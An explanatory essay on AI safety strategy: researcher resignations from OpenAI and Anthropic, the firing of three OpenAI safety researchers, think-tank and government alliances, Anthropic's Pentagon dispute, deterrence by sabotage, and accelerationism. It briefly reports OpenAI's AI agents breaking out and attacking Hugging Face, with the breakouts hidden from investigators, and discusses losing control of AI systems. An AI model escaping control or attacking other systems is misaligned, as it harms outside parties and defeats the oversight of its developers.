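Ngo also disliked Christiano's statement announcing his decision. It discussed the possibility of humanity losing control to AI, but Ngo thought Christiano expressed only excitement about OpenAI itself. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only days earlier, Ngo wrote, the public had learned that OpenAI hid details of previous breakouts from outside investigators. Ngo expected Christiano mainly to help OpenAI defuse criticism, unless Christiano made strong commitments to openness and showed he was willing to lose his position over them.

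Ngo then resigned his membership of Constellation, a shared office space for Redwood Research, Christiano's Alignment Research Center and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. He thought Christiano had the most influence on Constellation's strategy. He called his resignation a relatively small step and had removed a condemnation of Christiano from an earlier draft. He still considered Christiano far more morally serious than the executives at OpenAI or Anthropic.

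Some forum members defended a division of labour in which a few thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while others stay independent and speak freely. One reader thought it was crazy that people had to choose. Commenters also discussed how far Christiano had softened his tone because he was a director, though one found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

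Christiano's public call for a pause in November went further than one would expect from Ngo's criticism. But Ngo's standard is higher, since he wants directors to criticise the particular people who run the company as well as the industry's pace and security.

### The departures of autumn 2026

On 8 September, the day before Christiano published his statement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his resignation statement, in which he accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not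 deeply absorbed what was at stake. He believed that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

Coxon's account supports Ngo's claim that insiders say less in public than they think. It gives less support to the claim that silence changes their beliefs, because the people he describes at Anthropic were still afraid. Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake.

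Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company. His post had more than 150 million views within two days. The reporter who gave that figure in Fortune (2026) complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon had suggested some remedies, though mainly for companies and governments. He favoured agreements between American companies on the pace of development, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

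Coxon's resignation also drew a public statement from Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger could evidently speak bluntly in public while working there, but in this case it took a colleague's resignation to prompt him.

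Hubinger had managed Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He doubts that politicians will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing. He therefore wants stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety plans, and independent checks that companies follow them. Benton chose some distance from the companies but didn't cut ties, since an evaluator like METR still depends on them for access and on their staff for candid answers.

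Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, went further on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admitted that for a long time he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT's release made that impossible. His admission supports Ngo's view of how people deceive themselves. It also weakens the case for distance, because Bengio had made his career in a university, so staying out of AI companies does not by itself protect a researcher from motivated reasoning.

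Bengio said he was not judging those who stayed, and he acknowledged that they had far more information and resources than the public. But he urged them to leave because he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded in 2025 to build AI that will not scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he told readers that it lacked time "and people like you". This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it makes his appeal easier to accept than a call to give up the work altogether, because he was offering safety researchers another place to build AI.

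### Kulveit's reply and the problem of replacement

Jan Kulveit, who leads a small research group called ACS, replied to Ngo under *What just happened?* that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." At a retreat in early 2023, his group had spent a lot of time on why language models performed poorly and what would help, such as giving them space to think before answering and building software around them that let them act. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. ACS had trouble keeping people and raising money, while pursuing these ideas might have helped it grow and made its members rich or famous.

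Kulveit made a related point about Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity. Kokotajlo left OpenAI, gave up a great deal of money rather than sign an agreement restricting what he could say, and used the attention to warn about AI. An even wiser Kokotajlo, Kulveit argued, would never have joined OpenAI, and hardly anyone would then have noticed him. The same applies to Ngo, whose readers listen partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and to Coxon, since a mathematician who had turned down both companies would hardly have drawn 150 million views.

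Another commenter replied that he could probably earn ten times his income doing capabilities research, but would much rather not die. Kulveit doubted that most people could keep making that choice. In his experience, their beliefs drift towards whatever brings money and status, and being intelligent only helps them justify the change. Ngo largely agrees, but hopes that a few leaders who resist temptation will make it easier for others. Kulveit would rather change the incentives so that fewer people have to sacrifice themselves. Funders could help change them by supporting groups like ACS, although they would need a way to reward ideas that a group had deliberately kept to itself.

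Another drawback of leaving is that somebody else takes over the work. Benton describes safety researchers who feel that they must either stop and let less conscientious people replace them or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. This worry matters more for Benton's old job than for Coxon's. Someone who replaced Benton might care less about finding dangers. Coxon's work made models more capable, so even a less scrupulous successor could do little worse than continue it.

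Ngo uses the launch of ChatGPT to answer the replacement argument. He expects that its makers told themselves somebody else would launch something similar if they didn't. But the most likely rivals also employed researchers who worked in the name of alignment and gave themselves the same excuse. Ngo therefore advises people to choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves. This is good advice if others do follow. If one safety researcher leaves, someone less careful may take the job. A hundred leaving together might force the company to slow down, or the company might go ahead with nobody competent to warn it.

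### Refusing harmful work instead of resigning

In the week of Coxon's departure, a popular forum post urged staff at AI companies not to resign in protest, but to refuse harmful work and see whether the company fired them. If the whole company was plainly doing harm, they should stop working until it changed, for example by halting its training runs. The post argued that firing a respected colleague over a moral objection would make bigger headlines than a resignation, and that executives would lose the trust of staff and investors. Executives would therefore probably negotiate instead, and the objector would not be replaced by someone less courageous.

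Critics replied that AI companies can easily give an objector a harmless job and wait for a mistake that makes dismissal look reasonable. A person who resigns can choose when to leave and arrange press coverage, as one commenter inferred Coxon had done with the Wall Street Journal. An OpenAI researcher gave a more encouraging account of working inside a company. He said he had been committed from his first day to doing nothing harmful, which for him ruled out capabilities research. He added that his situation was unusual because he had a relaxed manager and an existing reputation in the field.

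Ngo thought the plan would not convince outsiders. He pointed out that strikers give up their wages, but an AI researcher who refuses to work would normally keep receiving a massive salary. He also expected many people to deceive themselves about which of their tasks were harmless. He suspected the post was popular because readers dislike conflict, and predicted they would object to a loud refusal too. He admitted he might be wrong about this, and said he would have minded the post less if it had presented refusal as one more option to consider and acknowledged that there were no examples of it working.

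### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. None had refused to work, but all three had posted on X in September about safety concerns or the need to control the pace of AI development, according to a CNBC report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

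OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson told TechCrunch there was a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and denied any retaliation. OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken.

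The researchers gave a different explanation in each case:

- Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job.
- Balesni worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. The three wrote that board members and executives had supported this work, that he had checked in with his managers, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
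- Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. By her account the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied any part in a leak to The Information about OpenAI's newest models. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

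Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak does not deny talking to METR, and the dispute is about whether he did so in a way that OpenAI allowed. The researchers wrote that policies "were being developed in real time" after the Hugging Face attack, which would make honest misunderstandings more likely and also make it easier for a company to find a violation if it wanted one. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review testing either account.

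As the forum post had predicted, the dismissals made headlines. But as its critics had warned, OpenAI could explain them without mentioning a moral objection. Wang thought the remaining staff would conclude that they could be fired too if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. If she is right, the dismissals also hurt Benton's plan, because METR cannot investigate a company well if its employees are afraid to talk.

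### What outsiders can verify

A person who works on AI safety at a company can leave publicly, stay and keep quiet, or stay and object. Outsiders see some of these choices much more than others.

| Choice | What outsiders can check | What they usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave publicly | The departure, the stated reasons and sometimes the money given up | What the person would have achieved by staying, and how careful the successor is |
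| Stay and keep quiet | The person's job and published research | Whether he or she argued with executives, and whether they listened |
| Stay and object | Public criticism, and whether the person keeps the job | Private refusals, and the real reason for a dismissal |

Ngo prefers leaving partly because everyone can see it, whereas a plan to agitate from inside is hard to verify and easy to rationalise. That is a good reason to trust people who leave, but it doesn't make them effective. A quiet insider who stops a dangerous release may do more good than a famous critic. Public attention, even 150 million views, is weak evidence that leaving works. The evidence would be stronger if companies or governments changed their practices after resignations, and if the teams that people left did not become less careful.

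Quiet insiders could support their case with dated memos, board minutes or testimony showing that their objections delayed a model or won resources for safety. Such records tend to appear late, if at all. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a silent insider is winning arguments or has stopped making them. Mira Murati testified about Altman's conduct more than two years after the board fired him, and only because of a lawsuit.

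The best evidence that open objection works would be a series of cases in which critics kept their jobs and the company changed its plans. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to, among others, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had joined a month earlier. The committee could commission an independent review and publish which policies the three had broken. If the review found serious misconduct, their case would reveal little about how OpenAI treats dissent, but if it found that the stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext, safety staff would have much less reason to believe that they can object and keep their jobs.

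## The case for working with national security bodies, and the limits set

Governments can force an AI company to stop, whereas resignations and board seats can only put pressure on it. Many people in the AI safety community have therefore looked for allies among defence and intelligence officials.

A government can order a company to report what it is building, submit to tests or halt a project. It can also help protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are most of what a thief needs to run a copy. Few companies could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service alone. Because only a handful of firms make the advanced chips that large models need, a government can slow a rival country's AI development by blocking exports. Governments would also have to negotiate any limits agreed between the major powers and check that everyone complies.

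The drawback is that security officials want powerful AI as well as safe AI. They may accept that the technology is dangerous and conclude that they must get it first. The systems they acquire could also help a leader seize power at home.

### CSET, RAND and the policy fellowships

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. The sum was nearly twice the foundation's grant to OpenAI. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Its director of strategy was Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board.

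Open Philanthropy wanted to change what security officials worried about. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the foundation thought officials often cared too much about technological superiority. Superiority does not prevent accidents, and pursuing it single-mindedly could make an arms race or a hasty first strike more likely. The foundation also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and prompt harmful regulation. It still gave CSET two more grants in 2021, bringing its total funding for the center to about $102 million.

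CSET's staff soon had direct influence. Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, as a 1970 law on staff exchanges allows. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on advanced chip exports to China. Those limits might give careful developers more time, but they also served the goal of technological superiority, which Open Philanthropy had warned officials not to pursue single-mindedly.

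Matheny went on to lead RAND, a research institute with long-standing ties to the US military. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and another $10.5 million in October. Matheny could spend the money at his discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. He divided the October gift among a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. Four later gifts on the same terms brought the total to $32 million.

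RAND also helped with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. No insider at a single company could have secured that requirement across the industry. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in 2024 that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. RAND had said it gave initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts.

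Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies and that RAND had ties to them. Matheny had been one of the five members of the outside trust that oversees Anthropic. Much of the letter concerns social media censorship, and it wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the AI companies' charitable arm. But the same small group of people did connect a foundation, a think tank, an AI company and the White House. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. His reply addressed a charge of personal misconduct, but not the broader complaint that one donor's money had shaped the pool of experts the government hired from.

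According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose first funder was Open Philanthropy, trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others in the Defense Department and the White House. Horizon says that it does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for ideology. The fairly even split between the parties supports this, but does not show whether the fellows share a view of AI risk.

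Much of this influence depended on who was president. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration later rescinded a chip export rule that Anthropic had urged it to keep.

### The testing institutes drop "safety" from their names

Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week and later hired Paul Christiano to lead its safety work. Both institutes had the technical skill to test the companies' models, which the AI safety community had wanted from government for years.

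In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to help American companies as well as test for national security risks.

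The new names helped the institutes survive under politicians who distrusted the word "safety", and the British institute still funds alignment research. The change mattered more for people worried about present-day harms, because a model that treats some citizens unfairly may not count as a security problem, while one that helps someone make a biological weapon would under any government.

### Aschenbrenner's race for a safe lead

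Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an alliance with the security state in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published online in June 2024. He had worked for the charitable fund of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange and then on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more intelligent than people. OpenAI fired him that April for leaking information. He blamed a memo in which he had called the company's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient", but OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason.

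Aschenbrenner argued that AI as capable as a person was strikingly plausible by 2027 if existing trends continued. Such systems could automate AI research, and superintelligence might follow quickly. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to build it before China did. He wanted the country to secure its laboratories against spies, keep the main data centres out of Gulf dictatorships and eventually bring the work under a government project. The plan also addressed safety, since a comfortable lead, unlike one of only a few weeks, would let the country slow down at the most dangerous moment.

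The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought a general or security official would read the essay and decide to act. Goldman (2025) reported in a Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner that policymakers and security officials did pass it around. Some safety researchers welcomed the attention, but others felt betrayed because one of their own had turned arguments for caution into a case for going faster.

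The critics' main charge is that Aschenbrenner's essay sped up the race he feared. Chinese officials could read it too, and each country's hurry gives the other a reason to hurry. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. Nobody has shown that the essay caused this recommendation. The United States had already restricted chip exports in 2022, so Aschenbrenner did not start the rivalry, but he made it easier for people worried about catastrophe to join it.

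Ngo, who knew Aschenbrenner personally, thinks Aschenbrenner told himself a race would happen anyway and he might as well make it slightly safer. Calling for a race was also a way to get safety ideas in front of more important people. Ngo remembers others arguing that American AI was more likely to be aligned because the alignment community had more influence in the United States. He considers this the same kind of self-deception he found among researchers at AI companies. He also rejects any suggestion that Aschenbrenner was an outsider. Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff, worked with Aschenbrenner at the FTX fund and later became engaged to him.

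Aschenbrenner's finances sharpened the criticism. When he published the essay, he launched a hedge fund with the same name, which bought shares in chipmakers, power companies and other firms likely to profit from AI. The fund's early backers included the investor Nat Friedman and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Its director of research was Carl Shulman, a respected thinker in effective altruism. Sholto Douglas, a friend at Anthropic, defended the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to gain a credible voice in finance by betting on his own forecasts.

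The fund managed $1.5 billion in October 2025 and more than $20 billion by mid-2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. *What just happened?* reports that it invested $400 million to remove a bottleneck in chip production, which would help everyone train larger models. Aschenbrenner had nearly all his wealth in the fund, so he stood to gain from the build-out he was urging on the government.

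In July 2026 AI shares fell sharply. Aschenbrenner's fund had borrowed to increase its bets, and when lenders demanded more collateral it had to sell most of its public shareholdings to the investment firm Citadel. It lost 65% in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then demanded information from the banks that had dealt with the fund, though Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, note that such an inquiry need not lead to any action. By November Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch with borrowed money. The losses are weak evidence of whether his strategy for the United States was sound, since he could have been right about AI and still borrowed too much.

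### Amodei's coalition of democracies and Tegmark's reply

Amodei proposed a broader alliance in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy so that more would join. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better by giving up the contest. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when democracy seemed to have won.

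Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), calling the plan a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he argued that everyone loses if any country builds human-level AI before anyone knows how to control it. He thought researchers were much closer to building such AI than to controlling it. He expected that if the democracies sped up, China would too, and both would neglect safety. One reader was dismayed to see "the good guys" at Anthropic fuelling the race.

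Another reader saw that the disagreement depends on whether permanent dictatorship or losing control to AI is more likely, and thought Amodei feared dictatorship much more. To use invented figures, suppose racing would cut the chance of permanent dictatorship from 30% to 15% but raise the chance of losing control from 10% to 30%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing would be a mistake. It would be the better choice if it raised the chance of losing control by only five points. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so people with different fears can look at the same evidence and choose different allies.

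Tegmark's alternative is to develop controllable AI tools as fast as possible and ban AI that nobody knows how to control. Each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as it does for medicines and aircraft. The United States and China could then coordinate their standards and press other countries to adopt them. He thought military leaders would accept this because they do not want to lose control of their own weapons. That is true of generals who believe they could lose control, but one who expects to keep it would still see a reason to race.

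The coalition would also concentrate power even if every system worked as intended. Countries outside it would receive benefits on terms set by a few governments with overwhelming military strength. Amodei can answer that a dictatorship with the same advantage would offer worse terms, but his plan depends on the coalition's members remaining democratic after they gain that advantage.

### Deterrence through sabotage

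Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He proposed a different strategy with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposed both a race to dominate and a voluntary pause. It argued that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be visible from space and would depend on many Chinese researchers, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. It also argued that a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want many of the abilities a pause would forbid, and no side could verify that the others had stopped.

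*Superintelligence Strategy* argued that a form of deterrence already existed and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a country close to superintelligence loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case. If every government understands this, none can expect to finish such a project, and so none should try.

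Sabotage could begin with spying and coerced insiders who tamper with training data. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply could follow, with missiles as a late resort that Hendrycks and colleagues thought would probably be unnecessary. To keep a crisis under control, governments should make clear in advance how they would escalate, put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They should also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small rogue states.

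This plan requires less trust than Amodei's, since no country has to believe that another is good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that such deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that sabotage could escalate into war. The danger would grow if companies became good at resisting cyberattacks, because missiles would then be the only credible threat left.

Deterrence also works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that a single undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or a workplace messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Christiano's remark that unsophisticated intruders got into both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggests they were right about the companies' defences. But if AI systems can improve their own algorithms as quickly as Christiano expects, a rival might have only weeks to discover the breakthrough, decide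 how serious it was and act. The nuclear powers did not face that problem, because new missiles took years to build and were easier to count.

Sabotage between states would not protect people from their own government, so somebody would still have to decide what a government may do with the AI it already has. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised that AI-driven surveillance could make a dictatorship unshakable, but they also wanted countries to adopt AI weapons and bring AI into military command.

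### Anthropic's defence work and its two refusals

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over that decision. Anthropic had already acted on much of Amodei's strategy. It was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Officials used Anthropic's model, Claude, to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyber operations. Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

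It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out two uses.

| Subject | What Anthropic supported | What it refused | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Mass surveillance of Americans | It is incompatible with democratic values |
| Weapons | Partially autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine | Weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved | Current AI is too unreliable, and proper oversight does not exist |

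Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was provisional. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Anthropic could therefore drop this limit if the technology improved. The limit on surveillance also had a gap, because it protected only Americans. Both limits were narrow exceptions within a close alliance, and Amodei said that to his knowledge they had not held back the armed forces' use of Claude.

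### The Pentagon's demand and its case against limits

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the later court opinion, recounts that he met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to Tom's Hardware, a $200 million contract was at stake. The Pentagon also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. He refused the Pentagon's demand on 26 February.

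Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the limits would have constrained the Pentagon little in practice. It objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful uses to allow.

That objection has some force for anyone who cares about broad human empowerment. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public did not choose Amodei and cannot dismiss him. A company that can veto what an elected government does with AI also has a great deal of power. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the two limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and agreed that the Pentagon could choose contractors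 who shared its vision.

The Pentagon did more than find another supplier. On 27 February, Trump announced that the whole federal government would stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei had said that this label was meant for adversaries of the United States and that no American company had ever received it. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

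Anthropic defended two limits on its work for the military but did not withdraw from that work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to fight the designation in court but also to supply Claude at nominal cost until the armed forces had a replacement. He apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences".

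### Two courts disagree

The government had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic's challenges went to two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which rested on a 2018 law about security in government purchasing. By two votes to one, the judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. The government had argued that Anthropic was a risk because it could alter or disable its own models.

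The argument applies beyond the dispute that produced it, because every developer can influence its models through training, updates and rules on what they will refuse to do. A government could therefore describe almost any safety measure it dislikes as a way for the supplier to interfere.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also warned that other American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive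 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's agreement and the response from safety advocates

The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI on the same day that Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic. OpenAI said that the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, and it revised the surveillance wording within days after critics complained. The important question was whether such terms added anything to existing law, because a contract that forbids only illegal surveillance still allows the bulk purchase of personal records that Amodei had described.

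Many people who worried about AI risk took Anthropic's side. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own companies to refuse the same demands, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement. People who wanted AI companies to keep their promises found it easy to support Anthropic, but some of them had spent years asking the government to take more control over AI companies and were now defending a company's right to refuse the government.

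The two positions are compatible if the government's power over AI companies is subject to law. A rule that makes every developer test its models for dangerous abilities applies to all of them equally, and a court can review it. A demand that one company drop its safeguards within three days, under threat of a blacklist, gives a single official far more discretion. CSET and RAND had focused on giving officials better advice, which helps little when an official understands the technology well enough and wants to use it without limits.

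Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of uses it thought wrong and hurt the company badly, but the Pentagon had another AI supplier within hours. Such a limit can protect the public only if every capable developer insists on it or Congress writes it into law.

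## Accelerationists, AI succession and disputes over acceptable goals

Accelerationists want powerful AI quickly because they expect it to cure diseases and make people richer, whereas security officials want it quickly because a rival might get it first. Accelerationists think the AI safety community is standing in the way, but the two communities still share investors and online forums. In 2025, three researchers from a group that AI safety donors had helped fund started a company to automate all human work.

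### The case for speed

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts, and its name is a joke about effective altruism. Its best-known advocate, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Verdon describes life, markets and technology as one physical process that gets better at capturing and using energy, and he thinks people should help it along.

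The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a more conventional argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called this "a form of murder". Delays in medicine have led to deaths. The malaria vaccine RTS,S spent 23 years in clinical trials, and *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* blames six of those years on precautions the World Health Organization took after other regulators had approved the vaccine.

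Whether this argument holds depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, roughly six million more people would die during a one-year delay. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the delay would have to lower it by 0.75 points. Anyone who thinks the danger is nearly as high as Christiano does, and that an extra year of safety work would remove a small part of it, has reason to prefer delay. Accelerationists usually reply that the danger is far smaller, or that waiting would not reduce it.

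They also fear central control more than they fear AI. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and leave fewer people in control of it. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, is harsher. His *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) compares effective altruists to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply. The Trump administration attacked the movement that month for promoting AI "doom", which critics told Forlini was a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

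Ngo's description of the safety community as structurally power-seeking gives Sankar's complaint some support. But removing restraints would not necessarily give ordinary people more power. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and Palantir sells software to armies and intelligence agencies. Without regulation, the public might get better products sooner but still have no say in what those companies build.

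Many accelerationists also say that nobody can steer technological progress. Techdirt calls this technological determinism and compares it to the Marxist belief that revolution was inevitable. The claim also conflicts with the argument that regulators can kill people by delaying AI, since delaying AI is a way of steering it. The malaria vaccine shows that regulators can hold a technology back for years. An accelerationist can consistently say that steering is possible but that governments do it badly, and evidence could settle that claim case by case.

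### Buterin's defensive alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023. He agreed that delaying most technologies does harm, but made an exception for AI because it could kill everyone or make a dictatorship permanent. He also distrusted plans to prevent these outcomes by giving a world authority control of AI. He proposed "d/acc" instead, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Under this approach, developers would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims online.

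This gives accelerationists and safety advocates plenty to work on together, since neither group objects to better vaccines. But some tools help attackers as well as defenders. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever runs it first, whether that is the software's owner or a thief. Better air filters would also do little against a superintelligence that nobody could switch off. Buterin seems to have taken this problem seriously, because in January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency, which few accelerationists would accept.

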